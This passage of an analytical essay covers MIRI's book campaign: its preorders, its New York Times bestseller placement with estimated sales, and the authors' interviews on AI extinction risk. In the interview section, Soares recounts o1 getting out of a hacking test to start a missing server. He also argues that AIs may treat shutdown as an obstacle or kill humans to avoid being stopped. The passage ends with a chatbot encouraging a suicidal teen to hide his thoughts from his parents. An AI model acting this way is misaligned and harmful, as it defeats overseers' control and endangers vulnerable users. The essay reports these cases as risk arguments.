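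The word "manipulate" is too strong for most of what MIRI did. It published its targets and its reasons, discouraged fake demand, and asked people to buy a book they could then read. Commercial publishers also chase preorders and boast about them. Nobody accuses Colleen Hoover's fans of cheating because they ordered her 2022 novel *It Starts with Us* early. Her publisher announced that it was the most preordered novel in Simon & Schuster's history, and *Wait, Colleen Hoover's new book sold how many copies* (Gaynor, 2022) reported that it had sold 800,000 copies by the end of its first day, including preorders.

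Fans can also move a book up the charts without the publisher planning it. In May 2023 a Twitter user called Bigolas Dickolas Wolfwood told followers to read the 2019 novel *This Is How You Lose the Time War* immediately, without looking anything up about it, and the book shot up Amazon's bestseller chart. MIRI's supporters made the same kind of recommendation, but they were working with sales targets and a printing schedule.

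The more important difference is why people bought. Hoover's readers wanted her next novel, and the people who followed that tweet were curious about the book. Many of MIRI's supporters already knew the argument and ordered partly to raise the book's rank, so their purchases were weaker evidence of public interest than the same number of purchases by strangers. This matters for MIRI's wider plan, in which a bestseller shows nervous politicians that many other people take the danger seriously. Ten thousand orders is about one for every 34,000 Americans, and a well-organised community can supply that many without any change in public opinion. A senator who sees "New York Times bestseller" on a cover can't tell whether the buyers were strangers or existing supporters.

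In *Avi Brach-Neufeld's Shortform*, Brach-Neufeld asked whether the book's profits were going to MIRI or another charity, and argued that authors who ask people to buy a book for the good of humanity shouldn't profit from it. Brach-Neufeld still planned to read it. The question was fair, because the campaign had asked people to treat a purchase almost as a donation. A clear statement about the royalties beside the preorder link would have answered it.

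Since then this kind of appeal has become routine in the same circles. In *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026), Garrison Lovely asked for help with a book about the AI industry. Lovely's publisher offered groups 20% off orders of 5 to 49 copies, rising to 40% for 100 or more. Lovely told readers that bulk orders are good for distribution but generally don't count towards bestseller rankings, so individual preorders would help the launch most. This is clearer than MIRI's first footnote, because a group organiser learns what a bulk order is good for as well as its limits. When Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 430* mentioned the book, Alexander said only that preorders were especially helpful and added "you know the deal by now".

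### What the drive produced

The first orders came quickly. A LessWrong reader who checked Amazon soon after the announcement found the book at number 5 in technology, number 11 in engineering and number 4,537 among all books. Another had briefly seen it in the 300s overall. The American edition also reached number 396 among all books on Amazon's British site. The first reader cautioned against reading much into the category rankings, because Amazon's categories are odd and nobody in the discussion knew how it counted preorders. The quick drop from the 300s into the thousands suggests a burst of orders from people who had just read the announcement.

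Bourgon reported in June that the strong early preorders surprised some of the publisher's staff, even though they had expected the book to be a big deal. But Bourgon didn't know whether the pace would last or was an initial boost that MIRI couldn't repeat.

The only public running total of preorders is second-hand. *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, written before publication, quotes a tweet that put preorders at around 5,000, "according to the q&a", and estimated that another 20,000 would make the book a number one bestseller. If the figure came from the event on 10 August, orders had averaged about 400 a week. To reach 10,000 by publication day, the book would have needed about 950 a week from then on, more than twice the earlier rate. It may have reached that rate, since advertising and press coverage were still to come, or it may have fallen short and made up the difference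 in shops, since purchases in publication week count the same as preorders. On publication day MIRI was still asking supporters to consider buying a few copies as Christmas gifts.

The book made the New York Times list. A LessWrong user celebrated this in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* as something the authors and "a large part of this community" had tried very hard to achieve. In March 2026, MIRI gave the community similar credit, writing that without its help "we might never have gotten on" the list, and then asked the same people to buy tickets for a documentary about AI. MIRI was right to say "might", because nobody knows how many supporters would have bought the book in its first week without a campaign.

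In May, a LessWrong reader opened a betting market on the number of preorders. MIRI did not give that number in its publication-day post, and neither MIRI nor the publisher appears to have released a final count since, so it is unclear whether the drive reached even the first of MIRI's three targets.

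## Reaching the bestseller lists

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025 at number 8 in hardcover nonfiction and number 7 in combined print and e-book nonfiction. It dropped off the hardcover list a week later. Judging by published sales of other books in the week it ranked eighth, reaching that position took fewer sales than readers might expect of a "New York Times bestseller".

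### How the Times compiles its lists

The New York Times ranks books by the number of copies sold from Sunday to Saturday, regardless of price. Thousands of outlets confidentially report their sales of hundreds of thousands of titles each week. The Times describes this panel as comprehensive and says it reflects sales in tens of thousands of stores of all sizes, but it doesn't say which stores report. According to an older Slate article, no list-maker tracks every sale in the country, so even the national lists extrapolate from a sample.

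The secrecy makes cheating harder. In *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, describes how the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out in 1966 which bookshops reported to the Times. Susann sent her readers to those shops and bought copies there herself, and *Valley of the Dolls* went to number one.

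Later authors preferred to buy in bulk. In 1995 it emerged that a business book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, had made the list because its authors hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. The same year, the Times began printing a dagger beside books with detectable bulk sales. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the bestseller team, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the paper wants its lists to "reflect organic demand". MIRI had this risk in mind when it told supporters not to buy books just to raise the figures. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an archive of the Times list, has no dagger beside MIRI's book, but it has none beside any other book that week either, so it may leave the symbols out.

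The New York Times publishes separate bestseller lists for different formats and puts cookbooks, diet books and self-help on their own advice list. A book about AI therefore doesn't have to outsell those books to reach the main nonfiction list.

Each bestseller list is dated about two weeks after the sales it reflects. The list dated 5 October covers 14 to 20 September, and the one dated 12 October covers 21 to 27 September. The American edition came out on Tuesday 16 September, so shops had five days to sell it in the first of those weeks. Four months of preorders also counted in that week.

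### One week at number 8

MIRI's book had strong competition. The actor Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers* was number one and *Confronting Evil*, by the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly and Josh Hammer, was second. Charlie Sheen's memoir was fourth, followed by a posthumous collection by the historian David McCullough, Jill Lepore's history of the US Constitution and Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*. Eight of the fifteen books were in their first week. Yudkowsky and Soares's book ranked above several new books by far better-known people, including the record producer Mark Ronson, the former senator Joe Manchin and the popular science writer Mary Roach.

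The book does not appear in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) for 12 October. Kamala Harris's campaign memoir, *107 Days*, debuted at number one, and several other new books entered below it, including Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, another warning about technology, at number 11. MIRI's book was also not on the New York Times hardcover list for 19 October.

It is unclear whether the British edition reached any bestseller list. A bookseller's description of it mentions two book-of-the-year selections from the press but no chart position. Publishers rarely leave out a chart position, so this is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

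### Why Publishers Weekly ranked it thirteenth

The book was not in the hardcover nonfiction top ten from Publishers Weekly (2025) for the same sales week. It was number 13 in the longer ranking, *Publisher's Weekly Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025). The magazine uses BookScan, Circana's count of American print sales, which draws on bookshops, wholesalers and distributors.

| Selected books, sales week ending 20 September | New York Times | Publishers Weekly |
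|---|---|---|
| McConaughey, *Poems & Prayers* | 1 | 2 |
| O'Reilly and Hammer, *Confronting Evil* | 2 | 5 |
| Sheen, *The Book of Sheen* | 4 | 8 |
| McCullough, *History Matters* | 5 | 9 |
| Lepore, *We the People* | 6 | 11 |
| Haidt, *The Anxious Generation* | 7 | Not in the top 15 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 8 | 13 |

Most of the gap comes from the kinds of books each list includes. The twelve titles above MIRI's book in Publishers Weekly included three cookbooks, a diet book based on the Bible and Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory*. Without those five, MIRI's book would have been eighth there too.

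The exact match between the two rankings is partly luck. Publishers Weekly ranks only fairly new books, so it left out Haidt's, which had already spent 78 weeks on the Times list. *The Avatar*, by the religious writer Jonathan Cahn, had the opposite effect because it was twelfth in Publishers Weekly but missing from the Times list.

BookScan and the Times list also differ on books of the same kind. In the following week, BookScan recorded 4,920 sales of a book on religion and politics by the comedian John Fugelsang and 4,181 of Kingsnorth's. Kingsnorth's book was eleventh on the Times list, while Fugelsang's wasn't in the top 15. The Times didn't explain the difference. Its panel may have sold the two books in different proportions than BookScan recorded, or its staff may have discounted some sales.

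E-book sales probably helped MIRI's book, since it ranked one place higher on the combined print and e-book list than on the hardcover list, even though the combined list also includes paperbacks. That would make sense for readers who spend a lot of time online.

The book did worse in Midwestern independent bookshops. The *Midwest Indie Bestseller List* (2025) for the week ending 21 September does not include it in the hardcover nonfiction top 15. Roach's *Replaceable You*, which finished five places below *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Times list, was second, McCullough was third and Lepore was eighth. One region can't represent the whole country, but this is the pattern to expect if many of the book's buyers had ordered online months earlier and relatively few found it in a shop.

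### Estimating first-week sales

Neither MIRI nor Little, Brown appears to have published a total for the book's first-week sales. BookScan figures for the titles ranked just above and below it give a reasonable range.

McCullough's *History Matters* sets the upper limit. According to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*, it had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in the week ending that day. Subtracting the second week leaves the first:

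15,205 − 5,988 = 9,217

It was ninth that week and MIRI's book was thirteenth, so MIRI's book sold fewer than about 9,200 hardcovers.

For the lower limit, the nearest book with usable figures is Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, which was fifteenth. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) gives its sales for the year as 243,293 by 6 September. By 27 September they had reached 260,189, including 6,006 in the final week. That leaves two weeks in between, which averaged:

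(260,189 − 243,293 − 6,006) ÷ 2 = 5,445

Nguyen's book may have sold somewhat more or less than the average in the second of those two weeks, which is the relevant one. But it sold steadily, between 5,300 and 6,700 copies in each of the other recorded weeks around then. MIRI's book ranked two places higher, so it probably sold at least 5,400 copies.

First-week American hardcover sales, including preorders, were therefore roughly 5,400 to 9,200. Total sales were higher, perhaps much higher, because this range leaves out e-books, audiobooks, the British edition and any shops that BookScan doesn't cover. Even at the top of the range, MIRI would have needed some of those other sales to reach its first target of 10,000 preorders.

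By the same arithmetic, McConaughey's first week comes to about 37,000 copies. The summer tweet put preorders at 5,000 and included an estimate that another 20,000 would make the book number one. That estimate was too optimistic, because 25,000 hardcovers would still have left the book well behind McConaughey's.

A place near the bottom of the list required far fewer sales. Books have generally reached the Times list with about 1,000 to 100,000 sales in a week, depending on the competition. In the week after MIRI's book appeared, a memoir by the comedian Kevin Fredericks was thirteenth with 3,767 BookScan sales.

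MIRI's book fell below that level almost at once. It missed Publishers Weekly's top 25 in its second week, which means it sold fewer than 3,694 hardcovers. That was a drop of at least 30% if the lower estimate for the first week is right. It missed the list again in the third week, when the cut-off was 3,735.

Drops like this are common. *History Matters* lost 35% of its sales in its second week, and *The Biblio Diet* lost about 80%. The preorder drive had made a drop more likely for MIRI's book, and the ranking didn't bring in enough new hardcover buyers to keep it on the list.

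### Betting on the list

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market site, had spent months arguing about whether the book would make the Times list. Any place in the longer online ranking counted, and the market's creator understood that ranking to cover 35 titles. The creator wanted the answer to depend on whether the cover could honestly say "New York Times Bestseller."

Some traders who bet against the book relied on base rates, or how often books of a given kind succeed. One put the rate for all books at 0.5% and complained that the market implied this one was more than 100 times as likely to succeed. Another answered that Little, Brown's books do much better, and estimated about 8% using the publisher's share of new titles and of bestsellers. A third had independently arrived at 5 to 10%. Someone posted chatbot estimates of 10% and 13%, and got the reply that chatbots make such numbers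 up. The odds that people mentioned in the discussion were far higher, at 60 to 70%.

They also disagreed about the title. One trader thought most ordinary people would see "everyone dies" and not buy the book, while another cited the success of *Oppenheimer* and *Black Mirror* as evidence that people like stories about doom. A trader who considered 70% optimistic but fair thought everything depended on the publisher's effort and publicity outside the usual circles. This trader wrote that the book's chance "probably goes to zero" if it stayed within the rationalist niche.

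The book made the list. A 70% forecast gave that outcome about nine times the probability that an 8% forecast did (0.70 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 8.8), but a single result can't show that 70% was the right figure. Still, the publisher's average was a poor guide to a book with thousands of organised supporters, and the sceptics gave those supporters too little weight. The trader who thought the niche could never be enough was probably wrong too. The book took eighth place with fewer than 9,200 hardcover sales, a number that the 20,000 or more rationalists in another trader's estimate could easily have bought, though nobody knows how many of them did buy the book.

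### What the placement was worth

The most certain gain was the bestseller label. Little, Brown's description of the book now begins with "INSTANT NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER", and the publisher can keep using the phrase for as long as the book is in print. The label omits that the book was eighth and that it stayed on the hardcover list for one week. MIRI wanted to show hesitant politicians that the subject was respectable, and for that purpose one week was nearly as useful as a much longer run.

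Shops also pay attention to the lists. According to the encyclopedia article *New York Times Bestseller List*, retailers give listed books preferential treatment and their own sections, in shops and online. Under *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong reader asked what being on the list implied, and another answered that bookshops give it a decent amount of weight because a listed book is a good bet to stock. Bookshops' attention would have been especially valuable for this book, which seems to have depended on online orders.

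Libraries put the book in front of their users by passing on the bestseller lists. The public libraries in Scarsdale, New York, and Los Gatos, California, circulate the Times rankings under their own names. A library in Indiana does the same with the Publishers Weekly list and notes which of its three locations has each title. It had ordered MIRI's book for one location, while every other nonfiction book in the top 15 was in stock or on order at two or more.

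McGrath told Horowitz-Ghazi that a listing has a "snowball effect", in which being named a bestseller makes a book sell more. That effect is hard to find here. Manifold had settled its market by the end of September, so the ranking was already public when the book missed the Publishers Weekly top 25 for the week ending 4 October. The listing may still have slowed the decline. Finding out would require knowing how the book would have sold without the listing, and the book's weekly sales figures would be a start.

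A bestseller label may also make it easier to book interviews. The Times could not rank the book until launch week's sales were in, so the label came too late for that week's appearances, such as the one on Steve Bannon's programme. MIRI's publicists could use it only for the second round of invitations.

The ranking counts purchases, so it is poor evidence of how many people read the book. The LessWrong reader who had asked about the list was puzzled that a bestseller had so few reviews on Amazon. This was partly because most buyers had owned their copies for only a few days. Some supporters had also bought copies mainly to help the campaign. The ranking would have included any copies that people who already agreed with Yudkowsky bought and never opened, but not library loans, even to readers who changed their minds about AI.

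## Press, podcasts and television

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold fewer than about 9,200 American hardcovers in its first week, and one popular podcast can reach many times that number of people. MIRI counted on interviews to present the argument to people who would never read the book. Soares was still giving interviews a year after publication.

### How the interviews came about

The publicist DEY ran the press campaign. In its release-day post, MIRI also asked supporters with contacts at news outlets, podcasts or YouTube channels to write to its media address. The book's website had a media kit for journalists.

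Some interviews grew out of requests for blurbs, because many of the media personalities who told MIRI that they don't really endorse books offered an interview instead. MIRI probably gained from these refusals, since an interview can last an hour and a blurb is only a few sentences long. Somebody who was curious about the book but unconvinced could also agree to an interview more easily, because a host can disagree with a guest throughout without embarrassment.

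Soares recorded at least one interview well before it came out. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he tells the host, Spencer Greenberg, that the book will be "hitting shelves September 16", but the episode is dated 16 October. It makes sense to hold an interview until the book is on sale, so that interested listeners can buy it at once, but a month was too long to help with the bestseller lists because the book had already dropped off the New York Times hardcover list.

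### Launch week

On 12 September, four days before the book came out, the New York Times ran a profile of Yudkowsky by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*. Yudkowsky had at first resisted being profiled, because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to persuade readers.

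Roose gave those readers good reasons not to dismiss Yudkowsky as a crank. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Yudkowsky therefore helped to start the AI race that he now wants to stop. This history also shows that people who build AI took him seriously, which may have counted for more with sceptical readers than a celebrity's blurb.

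Roose did not endorse the book's conclusion. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10% and saw essentially no chance of an international treaty. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares might deserve credit for "putting their cards on the table". Duleba had predicted this kind of reaction in 2024, when she argued that candour would set MIRI apart from more diplomatic organisations.

Yudkowsky had prepared for the attention. He trimmed his very long beard and replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap, which he described as "a result of observer feedback". When a fan suggested that one of his self-published works, an erotic fantasy novel, might put off potential readers, he took it off Amazon. MIRI had refused to make its message less strange, but changing the hat didn't alter the message, and the golden one might have distracted viewers from the argument.

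Roose also co-hosts the technology podcast Hard Fork, which released an interview with Yudkowsky on the same day. *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025) paired the interview with a discussion of Apple's annual iPhone event.

By the time MIRI published its release-day post, Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor had written about the book and interviewed both authors, and Soares had been on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. The Atlantic had printed a long, edited excerpt from the second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted". The chapter suited a magazine because readers can follow its account of how companies make AI without first accepting the book's prediction of human extinction.

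On publication day, the author and podcaster Sam Harris released *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a conversation with both authors. It covered whether AI might develop a survival instinct and why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical. Two days later, Soares appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk, in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). The launch also included an event at a Washington bookshop with Jon Wolfsthal, the former nuclear security adviser who had written the most strongly worded blurb.

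In a later newsletter, MIRI named CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS among the outlets that had interviewed the authors. The book's website has a longer list that includes the BBC, but MIRI heads it "Mentioned in", which could mean anything from a full interview to a single line. The list also includes AARP, the American organisation for older people. The AARP piece that MIRI cited on release day was a preview of 32 new books.

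### Audiences on the left, on the right and in between

In mid-October, Yudkowsky appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, hosted by a liberal New York Times columnist. Some supporters thought it was close to an ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders, because Klein was sceptical but sympathetic and covered all the main points. Others thought the format left too many steps of his argument unexplained, and noted that several of the most popular comments called him a poor communicator.

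Almost a year later, Soares spoke to another liberal audience on *What A Day*, a news podcast. The episode, Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026), covered recent AI hacks and remarks by Vice President Vance about the end times. In the show notes, the producers put the telephone number for Congress just below a link to the book, which directed listeners towards the political pressure that MIRI wanted.

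On the right, Bannon's programme reached Trump's populist supporters, and the podcast of the think tank American Compass reached people who work on conservative policy. Its host, Oren Cass, was openly sceptical. According to the description of *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, he pressed both authors on whether meaningful safeguards are possible and how society should weigh the drawbacks of stopping AI development. Rick Wilson, a former Republican strategist who turned against Trump, interviewed Soares in *AI* (2025). The campaign also reached *Breaking Points*, an online news programme with one host from the left and one from the right.

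Other programmes had no particular political audience. Hank Green is best known for science videos, and Greenberg's podcast is about ideas and psychology. The election forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova questioned Soares in Pushkin's *Society Is Betting on AI and the Outcomes Aren’t Looking Good*, part of a series about risk and decisions. Krys Boyd interviewed him in *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025) for KERA, a public broadcaster in Dallas.

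The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, chose Soares as the first guest on its relaunched podcast, in the interview aimed most directly at people in foreign policy. Bateman and Soares (2025) spent much of the episode, *Will AI Kill Us All?*, on treaties and how to enforce them.

The book's place on the bestseller list evidently helped to introduce the authors. Carnegie called it a New York Times bestseller when it published the interview on 25 September, and Wilson's producers did the same in November. The political scientist Yascha Mounk mentioned the list in his first sentence to Soares in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. The ranking gave hosts a quick way to explain why they were discussing such an odd-sounding book, though none of this proves that it won MIRI any invitations.

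The combined audience is much harder to measure. Carnegie, KERA and Clearer Thinking give no audience figures alongside their interviews. MIRI itself claims "millions of views", but view counts don't show how long people watched or whether they were persuaded.

### Who did the talking

Soares joked to Roose that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" and that he himself "wrote another negative 200%," meaning that he cut a great deal. Soares also did most of the interviews. In fifteen of the interviews and profiles from the launch and the year after it, Soares was the sole subject or guest of nine, Yudkowsky was the sole subject or guest of three, and both took part in the other three.

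The New York Times produced all three pieces that featured Yudkowsky alone: the profile, Hard Fork and Klein's show. He was the better-known author and had the more dramatic life story, so it isn't surprising that the most prestigious outlet wanted him. The rest of the schedule came closer to Duleba's hope of making Yudkowsky less central.

Roose asked Yudkowsky whether progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might give people better ways to control them. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison is memorable but gives doubters no reason to agree, because they object that Yudkowsky's theory lacks the kind of evidence that supports the theory of gravity.

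When Mounk asked what alignment researchers do all day, Soares praised them but explained why he wasn't reassured. He divided their work into interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. He compared these to two safety teams at a nuclear power plant, one trying to work out what is going on inside the reactor and the other measuring whether it is already exploding. Engineers ready to run a reactor, he said, would know how its fuel decays and why it shuts down if the power fails.

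Soares's answer is much better for a newcomer because he explains what kind of knowledge is missing, but he leaves out a large part of what companies do. Greenberg had listed these methods in his own interview: people write examples of good answers for a model to copy, they rate pairs of answers, another algorithm learns to predict those ratings, and the company adds written instructions. These direct attempts to shape how a model behaves may well be inadequate, and Soares told Greenberg why he thinks so, but Mounk's listeners could come away believing that nobody at the companies was making them.

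### Explaining where unwanted goals come from

Soares opened his interviews with Bateman, Greenberg, Mounk and Boyd by explaining the book's claim that modern AI is grown, not crafted. Engineers therefore can't look through its code for the cause of bad behaviour. He told Mounk, Greenberg and Boyd versions of a joke in which a programmer finds a line of code that switches on an appalling behaviour and switches it off. The behaviour was threatening reporters in Mounk's version, escaping from the lab in Greenberg's and acting like Hitler in Boyd's. For Bateman, he compared AI development to animal breeding, in which the breeder understands the pens but not the DNA.

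Mounk asked why a system trained to predict text would pursue anything beyond predicting it. Soares answered with the example of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking test, o1 had to steal secret files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to start one of them. Soares said the model got out of the test environment and started the missing server, adding a command that made the server hand over the file. He said OpenAI had trained o1 mainly on maths puzzles, so nobody had taught it to do this.

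Soares drew a general lesson from the story. Many people hope for an AI that can run a company for a year and still be as passive as a chatbot. He thinks those two goals conflict, because nobody finishes a long, difficult task without finding ways around obstacles. He compared people who want both to someone who wants a chess program that wins but still throws away its queen. If training rewards a system for overcoming nearly every obstacle, the system may treat an operator who tries to switch it off as another obstacle.

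Mounk pointed out that o1 had still been doing the job it was given, though in an unexpected way. Soares agreed that the story was only about initiative, and that he needed a separate argument to show that an AI's goals would be wrong.

Soares explained this to Mounk, Greenberg and Boyd with versions of an analogy about food. In some sense evolution trained people to eat healthily, but they acquired a taste for sugar, salt and fat, which used to go together with healthy food. Once they had the technology, they invented ice cream. Soares thinks companies are likewise training AI systems to want things that merely go together with being helpful, such as approval from users.

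Mounk objected that people have done fairly well despite ice cream and contraception. Soares replied that Mounk was judging by human standards. He said that a person who enjoys an evening with friends instead of visiting a sperm bank is failing by evolution's standard but doesn't mind, and that an AI might be just as satisfied with goals that have nothing to do with people. This is a good reply because it shows that whether people are doing well depends on whose aims one uses to judge. It still relies on the analogy between evolution and AI training, which MIRI's own Max Harms considers informative but limited.

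Boyd asked whether AI might be in its adolescence and would develop better judgement in time. Soares said that a smarter system would get better at telling true from false, but wouldn't start to care about different things. He gave the example that people now understand why they crave sugar, but this hasn't made vegetables taste any better to them.

### From strange goals to extinction

Bateman and Boyd both heard an analogy about builders who destroy an anthill to put up a skyscraper, even though they don't hate the ants. In the same way, an AI that didn't care about people would take the resources they need to live, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Soares gave Boyd a second reason, which was that people could be a nuisance. They might launch nuclear weapons or build a rival AI, and killing them might be easier than disarming them and checking that they stayed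 disarmed.

If the AI acts for the first reason, factories and power plants spread until the planet is too hot or too dark for people. If it acts for the second, it kills people deliberately, perhaps with a pandemic. The second reason also explains why an AI that controlled the planet wouldn't leave people a small part of it.

All of this assumes that an AI could win. Soares told the audiences of Bateman, Mounk and Boyd that by intelligence he means what separates people from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Humans began naked on the savannah, with hands too soft to dig up uranium, and still ended up with nuclear weapons. An AI confined to computers could make a similar start by paying or persuading people to do things for it.

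Bateman and Mounk each objected to that comparison because AI has human supervisors who can switch it off, whereas early humans had no smarter creature supervising them. Soares told Bateman that supervisors can learn a good deal from weak systems, but that they will get no second attempt if their methods fail on the first system strong enough to escape for good. He told Mounk that humanity certainly could switch AI off today, but that this would get harder as powerful chips spread. He gave both hosts examples of people ignoring warnings. He told Bateman, for instance, that people used to say nobody would ever allow an AI on the internet, and then companies put AI systems online as soon as they could.

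This last point was Soares's strongest reply to people who trust in supervision, because it doesn't depend on a theory of how AI systems think. But it shows only that companies have been careless with systems that couldn't do much harm. He said less about whether governments would stay as passive after a serious disaster.

### What fits into a short slot

Soares gave Bateman what he called "the very quick gloss" on why AI would kill everyone, and it ran to about 510 words. At a conversational pace of roughly 150 words a minute, a guest who speaks for two thirds of a five-minute television slot has time for about 500 words. The gloss would have used all of that time, leaving none to answer an objection or discuss the treaty.

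He gave Greenberg a shorter version, about 150 words or one minute long, and immediately worried that it was "maybe too abstract". The table compares these two answers with what he explained in the longer interviews.

| Step in the argument | One minute | Three and a half minutes | Long interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody designs an AI's goals directly | Stated | Explained | Explained with examples |
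| Training rewards persistence | Missing | Missing | Explained, with the o1 story |
| Goals end up near the target but not on it | Stated | Stated | Explained, with evolution and food |
| Strange goals lead to human deaths | Stated | Explained, with the ants | Two separate reasons |
| An AI could win | Assumed | Assumed | Explained, with the savannah |
| Replies to objections | Missing | Missing | Many |

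The short versions of the argument are much better at showing that serious people are worried than at explaining why. Viewers learn that companies grow AI and that everybody could die, but they miss much of the reasoning in between and have to take the connection on trust. This may have been enough for MIRI's purposes, since Duleba had expected a talk show to make people curious and a book or website to explain the argument afterwards.

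KERA's interview, also a public television programme, runs for 50 minutes, and Boyd gave Soares plenty of time to finish his answers. The interview with Mounk runs for 86 minutes, but only paying subscribers could hear the end, including a discussion of how to live happily with the threat of annihilation.

### "Would", "will" and the demand for a number

Boyd opened by remarking on how strong the American subtitle was, since it said that superhuman AI "would" kill us all, rather than "could" or "might". Soares told her that he and Yudkowsky had fought for that word because the publisher wanted "will". They chose "would", like the "if" in the title, because they think the world is heading for disaster but can still change course.

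The word "would" in the subtitle leaves open whether somebody will build a superintelligence, though the authors are no less sure of what would happen if somebody did. A subtitle with "will" would have implied that readers' deaths were settled, making it harder to recruit people for a campaign to prevent them. It would also have encouraged readers to think that the authors consider superintelligence inevitable, a mistake that Reason's reviewer made anyway.

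The hosts also asked how likely extinction was. When Yudkowsky first met Roose, he put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%. By the time of the book tour, he refused to give figures. He complained that people now trade probabilities of doom the way they used to trade astrological signs, and told them to "Stop making up these numbers." He thinks that if the danger is large and nobody knows when it will arrive, people should simply deal with it.

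There was a tactical reason to refuse to give a figure. Several sympathetic readers had objected to the book's near-certainty more than to anything else in it, and a figure such as 99.5% can start an argument about the last few percentage points. But Roose put the old figure in the first sentence of his profile, so it was the first thing readers learned about Yudkowsky's views.

Soares cited other people's estimates of the risk rather than his own. He told Boyd that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts it at 10% or more, and that heads of AI companies have spoken of a 25% chance that things go horribly wrong. Nobody, he argued, would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. He told Bateman that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapse. He thought the real odds were worse, but the comparisons show why someone far less pessimistic than him might still want to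 stop.

Boyd then asked whether such figures came out of thin air, and Soares seems to have agreed. He said that nobody has built anything much smarter than a human, so nobody really knows how it would go. That was honest, but it weakened the comparison he had just made, because engineers can estimate the risk of a bridge collapsing from measurements and past failures, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements. The figures still matter, because it's remarkable for the people building a technology to give such high estimates of its risk.

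His own wording varied. He told Mounk that "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence was that everyone on the planet would die. He told Greenberg that building it soon with anything like modern methods "would be a death sentence". A listener could take the first to mean a probability of 60% and the second to mean almost 100%.

He was much less sure about timing. He told Bateman that nobody knew whether superintelligence would arrive that year or in ten years, though it probably wouldn't take twenty. To explain how he could be confident about the outcome but not the details, he compared AI to a chess computer. As the computer improves, its next move gets harder to predict, but the winner gets easier to predict. The comparison assumes that people and AI would be opponents, which is a large part of what critics dispute. It therefore better supports the claim that a hostile superintelligence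 would win than the claim that there will be one.

### What the authors asked for

Soares told both Bateman and Boyd that governments should agree to stop the race to build AI that is smarter than people. He said that people could still keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, and researchers could go on using specialised AI to discover drugs. He told Boyd that such a treaty would be easier to police than limits on uranium, because only a few places can make the necessary chips and the data centres are too big to hide.

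When Boyd asked about the benefits people would lose, he conceded that a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. He compared companies chasing such benefits to a driver who sees a pile of gold at the bottom of a cliff and drives off the edge. Yudkowsky had answered the same question from Roose more curtly. He agreed that AI could be a great tutor and help discover drugs, but said, "Is that worth exterminating all life on Earth? No."

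Bateman, who has taken part in discussions about international rules for cyber operations, asked harder questions about the treaty, including why poorer countries would sign an agreement that froze the United States in first place and everyone else behind it. Soares answered that these countries could still catch up on ordinary uses of AI, and that the United States could let them use its chips remotely. Remote access would be a real concession, but it might not appeal to a country that worried about depending on the United States.

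Bateman then pointed out that the book accepts war as a last resort against a country that builds superintelligence, and asked what would happen if that country were North Korea, India or Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Soares set out several lines of defence:

1. Every government understands that building a superintelligence is against its own interests.
2. Inspectors monitor the treaty, and its members use whatever powers it gives them.
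3. Governments sabotage the project without violence, as the Stuxnet computer virus did to Iran's nuclear programme.
4. If all else fails, they use force, after making it clear in advance that they see such a project as a threat to their lives.

He added that a superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, because a war would probably leave survivors.

Bateman replied that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran, and that Israel and the United States later attacked it anyway. Soares said that "you start with the delaying actions". He had explained how governments might delay a confrontation with a nuclear power, but not how they would survive one. His best answer was the first line of defence, that a government that really believed the AI would kill its own people would have no reason to build it. The treaty therefore depends on persuading the governments most likely to break it, and American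 podcasts will not reach some of them.

Bateman's listeners heard the most controversial part of the policy discussed calmly and at length. Roose had described it in one sentence as a willingness to bomb data centres, and rejected it.

### Mounk's objection about chatbots and suicide

The sharpest disagreement in these interviews was about whether today's chatbots already show signs of goals that nobody intended. It began when Mounk asked why people couldn't wait for clear evidence of danger and then switch the machines off. Soares replied that evidence was already arriving and nobody was switching anything off. He cited a teenager who told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and wanted his parents to find out. The chatbot encouraged him to keep the thoughts from them.

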